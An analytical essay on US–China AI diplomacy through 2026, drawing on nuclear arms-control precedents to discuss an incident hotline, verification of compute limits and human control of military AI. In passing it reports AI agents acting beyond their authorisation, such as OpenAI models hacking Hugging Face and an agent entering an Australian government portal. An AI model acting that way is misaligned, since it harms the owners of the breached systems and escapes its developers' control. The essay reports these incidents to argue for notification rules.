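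Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

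In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win wide support when people believe a technology threatens their existence, but some of that support is weak or cynical. Secrecy played a large part and may have done harm. The public had influence but was often badly informed, and governments improvised more than they planned.

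Both governments also had reasons to think they could do without a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies were supplying American designs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, and American officials who believed him had little reason to make Moscow a better offer. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over three years after Baruch's speech.

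### Why later agreements succeeded

| Agreement | Date | Age of the technology | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | June 1946 | 11 months after the first atomic test | International ownership and inspection |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | June 1963 | 18 years | Test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 years | Instruments outside the other's territory |
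| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | 9 years after the first satellite | Visits to bases on the Moon, but no inspection of satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 years after the first atomic test | Inspectors at civilian sites in countries without the bomb |

The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, is the best argument for acting early. Neither superpower had come to depend on orbital bombs, and missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control, so each gave up something it hardly wanted. The Baruch Plan came even earlier in the development of its technology, but it would have taken away the most important weapon either country had or hoped to have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came too late for the five countries that already had the bomb, and let them keep it, but it was early enough for most other countries,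 which did not have one.

In October 1962, while Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in translation. The crisis prompted the two governments to agree eight months later to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. Officials had discussed such a link before the crisis, so they had an idea ready when their leaders wanted one. A crisis could also make rival powers willing to agree on AI rules, which is a reason to draft agreements before anyone is willing to sign them.

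Rough equality between rivals explains less about why they reach agreements. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, but each could already do the other terrible damage, and that seems to have been enough for an agreement. An agreement on AI could therefore make sense for Washington before China catches up, as long as Chinese AI can be used to cause harm that Americans want to prevent. Criminals using Chinese open models can already cause such harm.

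The difficulty of verification best explains what the agreements left out. The test ban covers explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from far away. It leaves out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

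There are too few cases to separate these causes cleanly. But the agreements that worked either required the rivals to give up little or covered behaviour that each side could observe. Crises mainly affected when the rivals signed.

### AI summits and the United Nations

In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree to limit anything.

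The next summits produced less agreement between the two rivals. In Seoul in May 2024, China took part but did not join the ministers' statement, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the main declaration and the United States refused. The organisers also dropped "safety" from the summits' names, calling the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit".

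Direct talks produced a more specific commitment. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it is only a sentence long and has no means of verification, and neither country was known to be planning to give AI that control. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so the main achievement was China's agreement.

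The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries four months later. The US and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions, which was easy because neither was binding.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Security Council heard more ambitious ideas on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. This is almost the reverse of the Baruch Plan, which required a complete system of control at the start. Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

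Others at the meeting worried about who would control the rules. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's models, but the closed models' safeguards blocked this, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. A treaty that restricted open models might therefore deprive some defenders of tools they need. Roytburg also points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few rich companies, including the two whose heads were asking for such measures.

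### What the two governments wrote down in September

The talks that led to the 2026 agreement began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. The American and other specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, however, considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

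Economic officials did much of the preparation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already met in Geneva under Biden.

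Trump and Xi described the talks very differently when they met in Washington. Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the meeting, Xi proposed that they continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

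The White House published its version of the results late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both versions, the governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in or by November, and would set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two points and no further detail.

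The wording differs slightly, with the American text referring to "super intelligence" or "SI" and the Chinese text to "AI". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new term, but Beijing did not use it. The difference could matter if the two sides don't treat the terms as synonyms and dispute whether an incident with an ordinary hacking tool belongs on the channel. Bessent's proposal limited the channel to national security, but neither text does.

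The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises between them and communicating during any that occur, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That would be useful because each side had recently suspected the other's motives. Trump had called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese state media had called Amodei's warnings fearmongering that would help the United States.

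### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent described a military pledge in a CNBC interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions from that interview. In the broadest version, Bessent said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The broadest version would cover a missile defence system that fires without waiting for its crew, but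 the other two probably would not. The American directive on autonomous weapons is compatible with the two narrower versions but would conflict with the broadest.

China's foreign ministry said Xi called for preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but its account does not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

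| Subject | Published by both governments | Known from American officials' remarks | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Sharing methods for testing models before release | Who attends, and how often |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish it | Alerts about "serious" incidents | Triggers, staffing and duty to respond |
| Guardrails | Nothing specific | Agreement on a minimum | What the minimum is |
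| Military decisions | Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Human involvement in major operations | Which operations, and what the human must do |

The channel may not be working yet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent still described it as something the governments had agreed to establish. He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

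Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took different public positions in Shenzhen. Xi wanted coordination, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI. Trump had taken the same position at the UN in September, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but in Shenzhen he also said that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. The leaders' positions are closer than they sound, because a government can reject a world regulator and still agree to warn one rival about accidents.

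China gives up little by taking Xi's position. A country that is behind usually gains from rules that restrain the one ahead, and in July Xi had also called for common technical standards, which would help Chinese exporters if China wrote them. This doesn't make his concern false, but a better test of both leaders will be what they put in writing about the incident channel, since that would bind them equally.

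### When should a government call?

Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Three incidents from 2026 show the difficulty. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face with no one in China involved. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal in Australia, a third country. In the autumn, an attacker broke into South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Limiting the rule to attacks on the other party would exclude all three, but requiring a report of every unauthorised action by an AI agent could produce more reports than anyone would read.

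Nuclear agreements are a better model than the hotline. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident if the radioactive release could cross a border and affect safety elsewhere.

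A similar rule for AI could require a call when a model acts outside its developer's control and could damage systems in another country. The caller would identify the model, the systems at risk and a technical contact. Governments would still argue about borderline cases, but staff on duty would know what to do in obvious ones.

Staffing the channel matters more for AI than it did for missiles in 1963, because an AI agent can move through thousands of computers while officials look for a translator. The channel therefore needs technical staff on duty at all hours, with permission to call the other side before their superiors have agreed on an explanation. Bessent and He can negotiate the channel, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to receiving overnight warnings about a rogue model.

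A hotline does not guarantee an answer either. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. It also suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials have tended to treat contact as a reward for good relations, while American officials have wanted it most when relations were bad. A written duty to acknowledge a warning within an hour, even without discussing it, would partly solve this problem. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments develop a habit of talking first, which would at least make an unanswered call more unusual.

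### How much checking does an agreement need?

A warning line needs very little verification. Governments can send test messages to check that it works, and one that receives no warning is roughly as well off as it would have been without the line. Officials may mistake silence for proof that nothing has happened, so they would need to keep monitoring for incidents themselves.

Sharing test methods requires little else from rival governments, because each can try a method on its own models. The difficulty is deciding which methods to share. A general method for measuring whether AI agents obey shutdown commands helps both sides, but a detailed test of hacking ability may reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed.

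Promises to keep humans in control of weapons are almost impossible to check from outside. The same drone can wait for an operator or fire by itself, depending on its software, and an army could change the setting in minutes. Even a person who approves a computer's targets has little real control if they approve one every few seconds. Such a promise is most believable for nuclear weapons, because leaders have their own strong reasons to make the decision themselves. On a battlefield, waiting for a human may lead to deaths or a lost engagement, so the temptation to cheat is much greater.

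A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be as hard to verify as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But the two governments' interests largely coincide, since a released disease could reach both countries and neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. Each could begin with measures that don't depend on the other's honesty, such as requiring its own developers to test whether their AI systems can help make biological weapons.

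A limit on training is much more demanding. Suppose both countries banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need almost ten months to reach the limit. If the country had a million such chips, each with a record of its work that nobody could falsify, the forbidden run would occupy 1% of them. The chance that inspectors who check n random chips will find at least one from the run is

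1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 230 checks, the chance is about 90%. That is a small number of chips to inspect, but the formula applies only to chips the inspectors know about. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If those were all H100s in one well-connected data centre, they could finish the same run in three weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but a cheat would need to hide only 10,000 of them.

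Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to address both problems in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of how they had trained each model, and inspectors would check that the training they described could have produced the fingerprints. Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory. Few factories can make such chips, which makes this tracking more realistic, but China would have to accept monitoring of its own factories as well as TSMC's.

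Satellites could help by revealing large data centres and their power lines. They can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as distant instruments in 1963 couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The limit on training would also need frequent revision, because training methods improve and a limit that stopped one dangerous model might not cover a later one that needs less computing power.

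An inspection that reveals enough to show whether a country is complying with an agreement may also reveal enough to make that country easier to attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is a main reason rivals seldom limit weapons. An inspector in an AI data centre, for example, might learn how to steal a model's weights or disable the cooling. Shavit's fingerprints are meant to reduce this problem by letting inspectors check a model without taking a copy. A strict limit on training is a poor choice for a first agreement until someone has shown that such a system works between countries that spy on each other.

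### Would talks cost the leader its advantage?

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust negotiations with China. If companies slow down while diplomats talk, a long negotiation could use up the American lead of four to nine months. China could ask for concessions in return for cooperation, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests before the September summit. In the models of racing, a leader that slows down alone can also tempt a hostile follower to gamble.

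Experience with cyber espionage supports some of this distrust. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms observed fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 a senior NSA official was saying that China had broken its promise. The agreement may have reduced intrusions temporarily, but it gave the United States no way to enforce it.

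Bessent's answer is to cooperate and compete at the same time. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". The administration followed this approach in November, when it announced new limits on rented chips three days before the summit. China still went ahead with the meeting, which is some evidence that Washington does not have to give up its controls to keep talking.

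The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, gives the fullest reply to the sceptics. Zhang and Du accept that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be safer if neither raced. They expect no slowdown, but they argue that the United States can benefit from working with China on safety without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. Both countries depend on the same software and supply chains, so both gain from containing an AI incident before it spreads through other countries.

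Zhang and Du admit that a company or government that reports a failure makes everyone safer, but bears the embarrassment alone and may show attackers where to strike. This is a serious problem for routine reports, but a smaller one in the emergency that the channel is mainly for. A government whose own model has broken into a rival's power grid has a selfish reason to call, because without a warning the rival may conclude that it is under attack and retaliate.

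The sceptics therefore have a strong case against an unverified limit on training, because the United States could lose its lead if China cheated. Their case against a channel for communicating about AI incidents is weak, because the channel would not change American research, chip controls or model releases. They have a moderate case against sharing test methods, and Washington could begin with methods that American institutes have already published.

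Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. By then their officials could name the offices at each end of the channel, agree on a first list of incidents to report and send a test message. The operators of the Washington–Moscow line have traditionally sent test messages every hour.
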